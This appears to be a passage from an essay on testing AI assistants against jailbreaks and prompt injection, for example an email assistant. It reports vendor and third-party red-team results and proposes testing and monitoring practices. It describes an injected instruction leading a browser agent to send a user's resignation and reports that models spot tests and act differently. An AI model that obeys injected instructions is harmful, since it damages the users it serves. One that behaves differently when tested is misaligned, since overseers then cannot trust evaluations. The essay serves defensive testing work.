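OpenAI's more recent results are better, though some of the most impressive figures come from fixed tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models generated its fixed jailbreak tests by trying to defeat earlier GPT models. Older models will do worse on prompts designed to beat them, just as Gemini 2.0 did on the fixed set.

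OpenAI reduced another source of bias by taking half of those prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used in training. It also ran adaptive tests in which attackers could read each answer and change their approach over a long conversation. Each attacker had a limited number of attempts, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those in its training. OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so they show how well the model resists attacks by itself.

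The system card reports two results for hidden instructions, from tests that used different attacks and counted success differently. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, measured per query. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from an earlier competition and estimated that 8.5% would succeed within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at a resistance rate of 99.79%, 1,000 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success, so that figure alone doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved.

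The Gray Swan attacks were also static, so an attacker who adapted them to Astra might succeed more often. But Astra's lower rate suggests that attackers can reuse fewer old methods than before, which matters because many attackers never develop their own.

Testing by outsiders can reveal problems that a developer's earlier results wouldn't predict. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment of that OpenAI model. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later. With the product's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one test, although the corresponding variant of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. OpenAI supplied new variants on November 6, and the updated version of the early variant refused every request in that test. Variants with all the production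 safeguards had refused throughout.

The production safeguards compensated for the weaker model, which shows the value of several layers. The perfect score after the repair is less informative because OpenAI already knew which behavior SecureBio had reported.

### How realistic are the attackers?

A developer could object that adaptive tests make products look worse than they are. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini without the additional protections in Google's products, and they did not limit how fast the attacker could send queries. A real scammer who sent thousands of suspicious emails would probably attract attention. AISI's experts are also much better at attacking models than most criminals. AISI warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

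Bullwinkel and colleagues found from Microsoft's experience that basic techniques often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. They also cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to evade a phishing detector, in which attackers relied on simple tricks. A red team that spends its whole budget on elaborate attacks may therefore miss the ones customers are most likely to face.

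It is better to vary the attacker's resources than to give up adaptive tests. The company could first give a tester one hour and $10 to attack the email assistant with public methods. It could then give a skilled team 40 hours, full knowledge of the defenses and a private copy of the assistant. If only the skilled team succeeds, the product resists casual scammers but not determined ones. If the first tester succeeds, even a casual scammer could get past the defenses, so it matters little whether the second test is realistic.

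Developers can also give their own attackers advantages that criminals lack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker for Atlas, the company's web browser with a built-in AI agent. The attacker can simulate how the agent would respond and read the agent's private reasoning before it tries again. It found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming campaign or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

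OpenAI responded to a new class of attacks by retraining the agent and strengthening the safeguards around it. OpenAI's account doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the update, so it shows that the process leads to repairs but not how much safer they made the browser. OpenAI considers hidden instructions, like scams against people, unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

### Six changes to the safety cycle

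A company that has copied a factory's plan-do-check-act cycle can keep the cycle's basic structure, but it needs to change when it tests, who does the testing and how long it trusts the results. The rules in the table are suggestions for the email assistant.

| Change | Possible rule | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Test when new attacks appear | Start an adaptive test within two working days of learning about a relevant attack | Security practice; ISO 45001 also requires a response to new information about hazards |
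| Use fresh testers | Include at least one person or firm new to the product in every major campaign | Security practice; workplace audits also use people from outside the process; benefit for AI untested |
| Leave some tests unannounced | Run two surprise tests a year | Workplace inspections and security exercises |
| Measure attacker effort | Record the hours, attempts and money spent before the first success | Security practice; no workplace equivalent |
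| Put expiry dates on results | Stop relying on a result for a severe hazard after 90 days | Workplace permits; the right period for AI is untested |
| Monitor live use | Check every attempt to send client records | Workplace gas alarms and security monitoring |

When a newly published attack triggers a retest, the tester should adapt the attack to the assistant, because an exact copy may fail for some trivial reason. Regular tests still matter, because attackers don't publish everything they discover. Before Astra's release, OpenAI retested the jailbreaks it already knew and ran a new round of red teaming, and it planned to have a team available day and night to investigate later findings. It is also working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which could help a small company decide which ones to test immediately.

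**Fresh testers.** People who have attacked the same product for a year may keep returning to the methods that worked before. Newcomers will waste some time learning how the product works, so they should join experienced testers instead of replacing them all. If the two groups first work separately, the company can also estimate how much both have missed:

estimated total = (routes the first group found × routes the second group found) ÷ routes both found

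Suppose the regular testers find 12 attack routes, the newcomers find 10, and 4 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30. Together the groups have found 18, so about 12 may remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method assumes that every route is equally easy to find, which is unlikely. Both groups will tend to find the easier routes, so the real number is probably higher. The estimate is also very rough because only four routes are on both lists.

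The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration normally inspects workplaces without warning, because a night shift that expects an inspector can close a machine's guard just for the visit. A surprise test of the email assistant would show whether anyone reads an alert at 3 a.m. and knows how to stop the assistant from sending email. A senior manager has to know about the test in advance.

Unlike a stamping press, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no written reasoning that showed an intention to underperform, but in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently.

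The model may recognize a test from its contents, even if the company keeps the date secret from employees. The company could run the same attack twice, once in its usual test environment and once in a copy filled with realistic mail. A large difference in results would be a reason to distrust the usual test, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, since the model might recognize both as tests. Nobody has established how well such disguises work.

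Laboratories rate some burglary-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools. This rating is a better model for AI defenses than a certificate that just reads "secure" because it allows for the expert eventually getting in. Workplace safety has no equivalent measure of attacker effort because hazards don't try to defeat safeguards.

The number of hours is of little use until the company compares it with what an attacker could gain. Suppose a skilled attacker's time is worth $150 an hour. An attack that takes 10 minutes to develop costs $25, and one that takes 7 hours costs $1,050. If one set of stolen records sells for $2,000, both attacks are profitable. The longer attack is much more profitable if it also works on a hundred other customers' copies. The company should therefore record how long the first person took to invent an attack and how long a second person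 needs to reuse it.

A defense can also lower an attack's success rate without increasing the effort needed to develop it. Google's training roughly halved the success rate of the best email attack on Gemini, but the number of queries needed to develop the attack fell slightly. A report that included only one of these measures would be misleading.

A permit to enter a storage tank usually lasts for one shift at most, because the air inside may become dangerous. A test result for an AI product should also have an expiry date, because a newly invented attack can make it outdated even if the product hasn't changed. After that date, managers shouldn't use the result to approve a release, though they can keep it to study trends. A period of 90 days is only a guess, and the company could shorten it if old attacks often start working again before the next test, or lengthen it if the results hardly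 change.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI stopped using two of its tests for hidden instructions because recent models already scored close to the maximum. The company could keep such a test as an easy way to check for old faults, but a perfect score would no longer be a reason to release a new version.

Even frequent tests leave gaps, so a company also needs to monitor its AI systems in use. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions with classifiers that can stop a task, and it admits that the classifiers will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

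False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a monitor is very accurate. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 messages a month, of which 10 contain a serious attack. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 0.1% of the ordinary messages, which is about 100. Of its 109 alerts, 9, or 8%, are real. The people on duty could check these alerts, which come to about four a day, but a false alarm rate of 1% would produce more than 30 a day, and they might start ignoring them. The company could have the monitor automatically block only the flagged messages that contain client records and leave the other flagged messages for a person to review.

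Attacks the monitor catches can also improve the tests. OpenAI adds techniques it sees real attackers use to its own testing, and the company could do the same with the nine attacks its monitor caught. It also needs to look for the tenth, for example by having someone read a random sample of the messages the monitor let through. With one missed attack among almost 100,000 messages, a sample of 1,000 would find it only about 1% of the time, so customer complaints and employee reports would still be more likely to reveal it.
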